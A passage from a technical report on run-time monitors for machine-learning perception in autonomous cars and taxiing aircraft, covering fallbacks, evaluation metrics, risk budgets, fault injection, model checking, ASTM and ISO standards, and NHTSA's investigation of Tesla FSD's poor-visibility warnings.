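The risk of stopping matters more when many alarms are false. In the earlier example with one violation in 1,000 runs, only 1.8% of alarms were real. If half of all real violations would end in a crash without the fallback, stopping prevents about nine crashes in every 1,000 alarms. If more than nine of those 1,000 stops cause a crash of similar severity, the car would be safer without the fallback. The designer therefore needs to estimate how dangerous each stop is on each type of road, and may need to accept more missed detections where stopping is most dangerous.

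### Handing over to a person

Some designs hand control to a human driver, and Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming this is always safe. If a driver takes five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time. With a heading error of one degree, it drifts 1.7 m, which is enough to leave its lane. The car therefore needs a fallback that works during those seconds. If it has only its last estimate to rely on, it should start braking before the driver responds.

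Remote operators are more useful after the vehicle has stopped. The air taxi first reaches a stable hover, then waits for help if the obstacle stays in its way. In the Dependability Cage, operators in a control centre can see the camera and lidar data, change the driving mode, steer the car remotely or send someone to it. The car takes back control only after an operator confirms that this is safe.

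Bad weather affects many vehicles at once, so there may be too few operators to help them all quickly. If fog stops 60 cars within a few minutes, and each of four operators needs two minutes per car, the last car waits about half an hour in its lane.

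## Testing the monitor, the switch and the fallback together

A fallback that stops a car safely on a test track can still lead to accidents if the alarm comes too late or if false alarms keep stopping the car in traffic. Testing the parts separately can't show this, so designers also have to test the whole machine and count both the harm the monitor prevents and the harm it causes.

### What a detector score leaves out

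Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots violations caught against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random image with a violation scores higher than a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A monitor can have a high AUROC even if its alarms all come too late to prevent anything. Suppose rain causes violations that last 60 s, and the monitor's score stays at its normal level for the first 5 s of each, then rises above every normal value. The AUROC is 0.96, but in the earlier example, the aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to start braking within 4.1 s, before any alarm would be raised.

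AUROC also gives harmless and dangerous violations the same weight, and it ignores what the machine does after an alarm.

### Harm prevented, harm remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that include these effects. Let $S$ be a safety score for a whole run, which drops if the run ends in an accident, and let $M$ be a score for how much of its task the machine completes. The subscript 0 means no monitor, $m$ means with the monitor, and $*$ means perfect perception. Averaged over all runs,

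$$\text{harm prevented} = S_m - S_0, \qquad \text{harm remaining} = S_* - S_m, \qquad \text{availability lost} = M_0 - M_m.$$

These measures are called safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The first two add up to $S_* - S_0$, all the harm that perception errors cause without a monitor. If false alarms cause accidents, $S_m$ falls, and the safety gain (the harm prevented) can be negative.

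A simulator can supply these numbers because it can repeat a run exactly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the dangerous events avoided and the needless interventions.

Guerin and colleagues did this for a simulated car that meets a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of image fault and scored the same monitor in two ways:

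| Scored on | Harm prevented | Harm remaining | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Whole runs | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

On single images, the monitor caught three quarters of the detector's errors with few false alarms. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single alarm ends a run, so even a modest false-alarm rate per image stops most runs early. The accident figures are rough because they are based on eight accidents in 53 runs (15%). Preventing four of the eight is compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The simulated car stopped instantly, so a real car would probably avoid fewer accidents.

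False alarms made a drone's emergency landing less safe, because if the monitor rejects every good landing area, the drone has to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual landing areas, but only about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed.

The measures can also help show whether an additional monitor is worth having. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, adding the monitor for the operational design domain to the other two raised the share of images with a correctly rejected error from 7.1% to 9.7%. It also raised the share with a wrongly rejected correct result from 20.2% to 31.1%, so the additional monitor rejected about four correct results for each additional error it caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is to abort a landing, which tests on single images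 can't measure.

### A risk budget

A designer can combine these effects by adding up the expected accidents from each cause. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of violations, $m$ the miss rate, $\phi$ the rate of false alarms, and $p$ the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. If every missed violation ends in an accident, then

$$\text{accidents per hour} = \lambda\,[\,m + (1-m)\,p\,] + \phi\,p.$$

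Suppose perception breaks its error limit once per 100 hours, the monitor misses 5% of violations, the fallback fails after 1% of alarms, and there is one false alarm per 1,000 hours. (All four figures are assumptions.) In 10,000 hours:

- There are 100 violations. The monitor misses five, which cause 5 accidents.
- The other 95 trigger the fallback, which fails in 1% of them and causes about 1 accident.
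- There are ten false alarms, which cause 0.1 accidents, or 1 in 100,000 hours.

The total is about 6 accidents, compared with 100 without a monitor. The table shows how the total changes if the designer halves one of the four figures, and repeats the calculation for one false alarm per hour:

| Improvement | Accidents in 10,000 h, one false alarm per 1,000 h | Accidents in 10,000 h, one false alarm per hour |
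|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 106 |
| Half as many violations | 3.1 | 103 |
| Half the miss rate | 3.6 | 103 |
| Half the fallback failure rate | 5.5 | 55 |
| Half as many false alarms | 6.0 | 56 |

When false alarms are rare, better perception helps most, closely followed by a lower miss rate. With one false alarm per hour, the machine has more accidents than it would without a monitor, and only a safer fallback or fewer false alarms would help much. At one false alarm per 20 hours, improving perception or the miss rate helps about as much as improving the fallback or the false alarm rate.

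The same budget can help choose the alarm threshold. Halving the miss rate prevents about 2.5 accidents in 10,000 hours. Lowering the threshold to do this is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than about 250 false alarms in that time, or one every 40 hours.

Assuming that every missed violation causes an accident is pessimistic, since many violations are harmless. If only one in ten would do harm, missed violations cause 0.5 accidents in 10,000 hours, while fallback failures after true alarms still cause about 1. Improving the fallback can then prevent more accidents than improving the monitor, even when false alarms are rare.

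The fallback's failure rate has to come from tests in the conditions that trigger the fallback. If rain causes most violations, a rate measured on a dry runway will be too low, because the aircraft also brakes less well in the rain.

### Fault injection

If violations occur once per 100 hours, a designer would have to wait 30,000 hours to see 300. Fault injection causes violations on purpose, usually in a simulator. The designer has to choose which faults to inject, where in the system, and when.

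Choosing faults at random is inefficient because most faults do nothing dangerous. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) instead started from a hazard analysis of the driver-assistance software openpilot. The analysis lists commands that would be unsafe in particular situations and their possible causes, which the test then injects. For the taxiing aircraft, the list might include rain, glare, snow, a dirty or displaced lens, a frozen image, and cracks that resemble the centreline, each at several strengths. It should also include faults outside the camera, such as a lost alarm message or a weak brake.

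An offset added directly to the position estimate is easy to control and tests the switch and the fallback well. But it leaves the camera image unchanged, so a monitor that scores images can't react to it. To test such a monitor, the designer has to alter the image or the simulated scene, then compare the estimate with the true state to confirm that a violation occurred. In the pedestrian simulations, for example, smoke in one image left the detection correct, while sun flare in another hid the pedestrian from the detector.

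A fault's start time matters because the same fault can be harmless at one moment and fatal at another. In an example from *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a car was travelling on a motorway at 33.5 m/s. The injector raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 only after the car's safety margin had shrunk from 20 m to 2 m, and the car crashed. The openpilot tests also started faults when distance and speed reached dangerous values.

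The taxiing aircraft's response deadline depends on its position when the violation begins. At 5 m/s, pointing 7 degrees outwards and with the earlier braking assumptions, it must start braking within 7.3 s if it was on the centreline, 2.4 s if it was 3 m out and 0.8 s if it was 4 m out. A system that takes 3 s to start braking would therefore fail every test that began 3 m out, even if it passed every test that began on the centreline.

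The designer should also start faults during the handover, for example just before the fallback takes control or while the switch is returning control to the camera. Some faults should grow slowly, since a gradual error may stay below the alarm threshold for longer than a sudden one.

### How many violations to inject

If a monitor catches all of 300 independent injected violations, the designer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. A monitor with a true miss rate of $r$ has a $(1-r)^n$ chance of catching all $n$ violations, which is 4.9% for $r = 1\%$ and $n = 300$. In general, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after $n$ violations with no misses is about $3/n$, so supporting a miss rate below 0.1% requires the monitor to catch all of about 3,000 violations.

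The test needs about 470 violations to support the same claim of 1% if the monitor misses one, and about 630 if it misses two. If the designer changes the monitor after a miss, the test has to start again with new violations.

The result covers only the kinds of violation injected, in the proportions injected. If half of the 300 were rain and half were glare, the upper limit on the miss rate for each kind alone is 2%, and the test provides no evidence about a cracked lens. Random start times cause a similar problem. If each run lasts 60 s and only 2 s of it are critical, about ten of the 300 faults will start in those 2 s. Ten successes support only the claim that the miss rate for faults starting then is below 26%.

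The same arithmetic can be used for tests of the whole loop. If 300 injected violations lead to no accidents, the combined rate of late alarms, failed switches and failed fallbacks is probably below 1%. If a violation occurs once per 100 hours, violations would then cause less than one accident per 10,000 hours. The rate of violations has to be estimated from experience in service.

Fault injection can't measure the false-alarm rate, because that depends on ordinary operation. To support a claim of at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, the machine has to run for about 3,000 hours without one.

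### Model checking the monitored loop

A model checker computes the probability of an accident over all possible runs of a simplified system, so it can find rare sequences that tests would miss. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM to analyse TaxiNet's control loop with and without a run-time guard:

1. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three.
2. On 11,108 images, they counted how often the network gave each estimate for each true band. When the aircraft pointed right, the network's estimate was "right" in 51.6% of images, "straight" in 37.7% and "left" in 10.7%.
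3. They added the controller, which turns each estimate into a steering command, and a simple model of how the aircraft moves.
4. PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would end up more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off its heading within a given number of steps.
5. They repeated the calculation with the guard, using only the 9,125 images that passed its check.

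The guard uses values inside the network to predict position errors over 1 m or heading errors over 5 degrees. On the images that passed the guard, the network mistook right for left in 4.8% of cases instead of 10.7%.

The guard made both kinds of accident less likely, and the model rarely aborted a run. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot these results without listing them, but the first two steps can be calculated from their published frequencies. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead has a 27% chance of turning right by mistake. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of both errors is therefore about 1.0%. With the guard, the chances are 24% and 1.8%, which gives 0.4%. Both results are far too high for a real aircraft, though the coarse model exaggerates the danger because a single turn moves the aircraft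 into the next band.

The model also treats errors in successive images as independent, so the real probability may well be higher. The confidence intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the images. For example, the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. The intervals also took so long to compute that they cover only four steps.

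An abort ends the run, as in the work on the weakest assumption. A designer could add a braking stage with its own chance of failure, then use PRISM to calculate the risk of the whole system.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, use a probabilistic model of a similar taxiing loop as an onboard monitor. It estimates the probability that the aircraft is more than 2 m from the centreline, now and over the next 2 s. They based the 2 s on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2 m limit. The system uses these estimates to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

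They tested it with a perception network trained only on clear mornings and afternoons. Under midday overcast, when the aircraft was more than 2 m off, the network's own estimate showed this in 1% of cases and the monitor detected it in 99%. But the monitor also reported a violation in 20% of cases when the aircraft was within the limit. If every false alarm led to a stop, the aircraft would hardly move. The published results don't include how many taxi runs ended safely or stopped needlessly, so they show that the monitor classifies positions well but not how much safer it makes the aircraft.

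### When every part passes and the whole fails

Many failures of a monitored system arise from interactions between its parts. To find them, test engineers need to record the machine's true state throughout each test, as well as when each violation begins, when the alarm sounds, when the brakes respond and where the machine stops.

| What goes wrong | How it shows in the test record |
|---|---|
| Each delay is within its own limit, but together they are too long | The alarm comes before the response deadline and the brakes respond after it |
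| The fallback starts from an estimate that was already wrong | The true error at the handover is larger than the fallback's proof allows |
| The conditions that break perception also weaken the fallback | Stopping distances are longer after true alarms than in separate tests of the fallback |
| The monitor and the fallback rely on the same faulty sensor or clock | The alarm is missing or late in the same runs in which the fallback fails |
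| The monitor shares a processor with the planner and slows down in busy scenes | The time from image to score rises with the number of objects in view |
| The switch returns control before perception has recovered | A second alarm follows soon after the return, or control changes several times within seconds |
| A false alarm stops the machine in a dangerous place | Accidents occur in runs in which perception never broke its error limit |
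| Slowing down changes the images, and the old alarm threshold no longer suits them | The miss rate or false-alarm rate changes after the first command to slow down |

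## What the standards require and what happens in the field

Safety standards use the word "monitoring" for two activities. The first happens inside a single vehicle, where a monitor has a few seconds to raise an alarm about the perception module. The second happens at the manufacturer after release, where engineers collect records from many vehicles over weeks or months to check whether the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to use, still holds. Fleet monitoring is too slow to help an aircraft that is already drifting towards the grass. But engineers can't tell from on-board alarms alone that the alarm threshold is too high, because a missed violation produces no alarm.

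### Run-time assurance for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, covers only the on-board activity. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it for functions, such as neural networks, that designers can't certify by the usual methods, and calls them complex functions. Four components surround the complex function, and each must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that it was developed rigorously. ASTM leaves the choice of tests to the designer, so the last column gives examples for the taxiing aircraft.

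| Component | Main requirements | Evidence an assessor might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Check the range and consistency of incoming data, and compute their accuracy and delay | The source of each accuracy figure, and tests with frozen, late and drifting data |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and select a recovery function | The miss rate on independent violations, and detection delays compared with the response deadline |
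| Switch | Take instructions only from the monitor, and always pass on exactly one command | A proof of the switching logic, and tests with lost messages |
| Recovery function | Use only assured data, have a command ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its bounds | Stopping distances on wet and dry runways with the camera disconnected |

An appendix describes a system of this kind, already in service on US Air Force F-16s, in which the complex function is the pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of terrain.

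The designer of the taxiing aircraft has to decide which parts of it to treat as the complex function. If the complex function is only the perception module, the recovery function has to supply another position estimate, which an aircraft with one camera doesn't have. If the complex function also includes the controller, the recovery function only has to supply another command, such as full braking. Braking doesn't need a camera, so it can meet the rule about assured data.

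That rule is harder for the monitor to meet. The camera's estimate is unassured until the input manager has checked that it is in range and consistent with other measurements and known models of motion, but a slowly growing position error can pass these checks. The input manager also has to compute the estimate's accuracy, which is unknown. Using the error limit from calibration as the accuracy figure would be circular, because that figure is correct only while perception keeps to its contract.

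ASTM's text would allow a neural-network monitor as an additional check, but an assured monitor must still cover every condition in which the aircraft operates.

The practice requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. It only recommends that they choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. A designer could therefore meet the mandatory requirements with a monitor that stops the aircraft on most runs.

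### The coverage test

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the system can be relied on. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the set of operating points at which monitor $j$ provably detects misbehaviour, and $D_{R_i}$ the set at which recovery function $i$ provably keeps the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is

$$D = \Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Bigr) \cap \Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Bigr),$$

so every point in it has at least one monitor and at least one recovery function.

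Suppose tests show that the taxiing aircraft's monitor works in daylight on wet and dry runways, but not at night. They also show that braking keeps the aircraft on the runway at up to 8 m/s when it is dry and 5 m/s when it is wet, but at no useful speed on ice. The system's coverage is then daylight taxiing on dry and wet runways, up to those speeds. It excludes night because the monitor doesn't work then, and ice because there is no working recovery function. The designer must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage. A clock is enough to exclude night, but the system needs some way to detect ice.

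The formula can include unsafe points. The deadline given earlier for an aircraft 3 m from the centreline is 2.4 s, so a monitor that takes 3 s is too late, even though the point has both a monitor and a recovery function. The separate requirement on delays addresses this, so an assessor has to check coverage and timing together.

### The draft and the published text

The paper *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021) described the practice while ASTM's committees were still voting on the draft. It is still useful for the reasoning behind the practice, but the published text differs from its description in several places.

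They write that the four components must have the same assurance level as the complex function would need. If a failure of the function would call for level A, the highest, then the monitor, switch and recovery function all need level A. The published text of F3269-21 requires only the "necessary level of assurance". The designer sets this level in the specification for the whole system and should base it on a safety assessment. The two rules may often lead to the same level, but the published text also lets designers combine several monitors to reach the required level, so it is wrong to cite the same-level rule as a requirement of F3269-21.

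When the draft was written, the working group hadn't decided whether the complex function's output should pass through the input manager. In the published version, it does if the monitor uses that output. The published version also requires the monitor to support switching from one recovery function to another, and to have an order of priority when several are available. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the draft left such matters out of its requirements because they were too specific to each design.

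ASTM claims that run-time assurance lets engineers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is realistic if the monitor compares the aircraft's position with GPS. It is less realistic if the monitor's threshold was set using the old network's violations, because a retrained network may fail on different images. In that case, the designer has to recalibrate the monitor after each upgrade.

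### Standards for road vehicles

Several documents cover perception monitoring in road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when no component has failed. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. For example, if a camera system overestimates the distance to the next car in low sun, the sun is the triggering condition and the system's poor performance is the functional insufficiency. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by component faults.

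UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address, including how perception performs across the whole operational design domain, but it sets no pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adapts the approach of the two ISO standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years. ISO reviews its full standards at least every five years, so ISO 21448 is due for review by 2027.

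| Document | In the vehicle, in real time | Across the fleet, after release | Evidence an assessor might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No particular monitor, but monitoring and restricted operation are possible ways to reduce risk | A process for finding and evaluating new hazards | Test results for each triggering condition, validation results and a field-monitoring plan |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | An argument that the vehicle handles perception failures and departures from its operational design domain | Safety performance indicators, with corrections to the safety case when needed | The full safety case, an independent assessment and indicator data |
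| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Design measures that limit the effects of errors by the AI system | Continued checks that the safety argument still holds | Safety requirements for the network and records of its training and test data |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range | Monitoring and reporting of safety-relevant events | Tests and an audit for the approval authority |

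The UN regulation most directly requires an on-board perception monitor. A manufacturer might meet this requirement by having the car slow down in poor visibility or ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally has to wait at least 10 s before it begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, so its perception has to stay good enough to steer by until then. UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision and also requires manufacturers to monitor them in service.

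None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for a perception monitor, so two manufacturers could comply with very different monitors. The assessor has to judge whether the figures in each safety case are low enough and whether the evidence supports them.

### From an error limit to a fleet indicator

Checking an error limit requires the true state, which may become available after a journey. If the taxiing aircraft records raw GPS signals with a suitable receiver, engineers can later combine them with recordings from a fixed station to reconstruct the aircraft's path much more precisely. They can then count the violations, as they would in a simulator.

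UL 4600 uses the term safety performance indicator for a measured quantity with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. Take the earlier risk budget, with one violation per 100 hours, a miss rate of 5% and about six accidents in 10,000 hours. Suppose the engineers reconstruct 1,000 hours, chosen at random from the fleet. Each threshold below has less than a 5% chance of being reached if the safety case is right:

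| Indicator | Expected in 1,000 h | Threshold | Chance of reaching the threshold if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| Missed violations | 0.5 | 3 | 8% |
| Accidents | 0.6 | 3 | 12% |

Counting violations gives a much earlier warning than counting accidents. Detecting a doubled miss rate with the same 84% probability would take about 20,000 reconstructed hours. The table's figures are for violations that occur independently. If violations cluster on wet days, the engineers need higher thresholds or more data.

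The flight hours used to measure the miss rate have to be a random sample. If aircraft upload recordings only after an alarm, engineers never see the violations that the monitor missed. If it missed 50 out of 1,000 violations, they would receive only the 950 that triggered an alarm and calculate a miss rate of zero instead of 5%.

The manufacturer should also decide in advance what it will do when an indicator reaches its threshold. For the taxiing aircraft, the manufacturer could lower the speed limit in rain until it has recalibrated the monitor. Without such a plan, the fleet may keep operating for months under a safety case that is known to be doubtful.

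### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

An investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concerns a monitor that is already in millions of cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and intervene if necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It then added a degradation detection system to recognise when the cameras couldn't see well enough and warn the driver. In run-time assurance terms, the detection system is the monitor and the driver is the fallback.

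NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. NHTSA has to complete it before seeking a recall, according to the Reuters report *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (Malay Mail, 2026).

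The analysis lists nine crashes. One was fatal, and another probably caused the only reported injury. NHTSA is examining six more crashes that may be related. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in which the system didn't detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

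How late is too late depends on speed and on the driver. If a car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed $v$, the driver takes a time $\tau$ to start braking, and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$, the alert has to come at least

$$\tau + \frac{v}{2a}$$

before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. At 100 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², the second term is 2.3 s. An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 s therefore needs an alert 3.8 s ahead, and one who takes 5 s to look up needs 7.3 s. If the alert comes 1 s ahead, neither driver will have touched the brake before the impact.

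These crashes don't show how often the monitor fails. NHTSA selected them because they ended badly, and its summary doesn't include how often the system warned drivers in time or how often poor visibility had no consequence. The agency also hasn't concluded that there is a defect. It says its findings raise concerns, which the engineering analysis will examine further.

### Tesla's update

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. When it later analysed the nine crashes, it concluded that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of them. That wording would cover even a slightly earlier warning, whether or not it gave the driver enough time to respond. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, the other six would still have happened.

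In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also told investors in April 2025 about a method called direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla claimed that this method eliminates degradation from glare. If so, the method reduces violations in glare, but this wouldn't show that the monitor works in dust or fog.

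### What the regulator asked for

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them ask for the quantities that a designer needs to evaluate any perception monitor:

| Information requested | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | Detection delay |
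| The times from recognition to the alert and from the alert to disengagement | How much time the driver has to take over |
| Correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and thresholds for two versions of the detector | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and unnecessary slowing, with their effect on detection | Whether fewer false alarms led to more misses |
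| Poor-visibility conditions that the system can't recognise | Gaps in the monitor's coverage |
| Data on how quickly drivers react | Whether the fallback can start before the deadline |

The detection delay in the first row may differ from the delay used for a perception contract. Fog can appear well before it causes a large error, or a camera can miss a vehicle in conditions that the detector doesn't count as poor visibility. NHTSA also asked how many of the training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, since an overall miss rate could hide poor performance in one of those conditions.

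Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any tests of how the changes affected safety. Without a chime, false alerts may annoy drivers less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss a real one. That would delay the fallback even if the monitor detected the problem on time.

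NHTSA also asked Tesla whether 15 public statements match what the system can do. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla states on its website that drivers must actively supervise the system. But a driver who believes it works in all conditions has less reason to watch for glare, and may take longer to respond to a warning.

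ASTM's practice doesn't apply to cars, but it allows a person to act as the recovery function and requires that function to have its output ready when the monitor selects it. NHTSA's letter raises the same issue of readiness, because the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

### Tesla's answers and the current position

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the details of each crash, the history of software changes, the descriptions of driver alerts and the effects of reducing false alarms. The answers on detection times and the detector's accuracy were still due in August.

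The public may not see the most useful figures. In the earlier phase, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, so NHTSA published no version of it. Most of what the public knows about Tesla's position on the nine crashes comes from the agency's summaries. Tesla didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment in March.

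The investigation was still open in mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* mentioned it while covering another crash. On 13 October, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so this crash isn't yet evidence about degradation detection.

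### Missing crashes in fleet data

The case also shows how difficult it can be to monitor a fleet after release. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so the true number of crashes may be higher than the nine it has identified so far.

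Reports can also arrive late. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024. NHTSA opened a separate audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. An indicator that counts crashes by month would be too low for the most recent months and would rise as the late reports arrived.

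Senator Markey's office argued in a letter that Tesla's figures may leave out some of the most serious crashes, because Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash disables the car's communication system. A manufacturer can reduce this gap by comparing its records with police reports and insurance claims, and by treating a car that suddenly stops transmitting as a possible crash until someone has checked.
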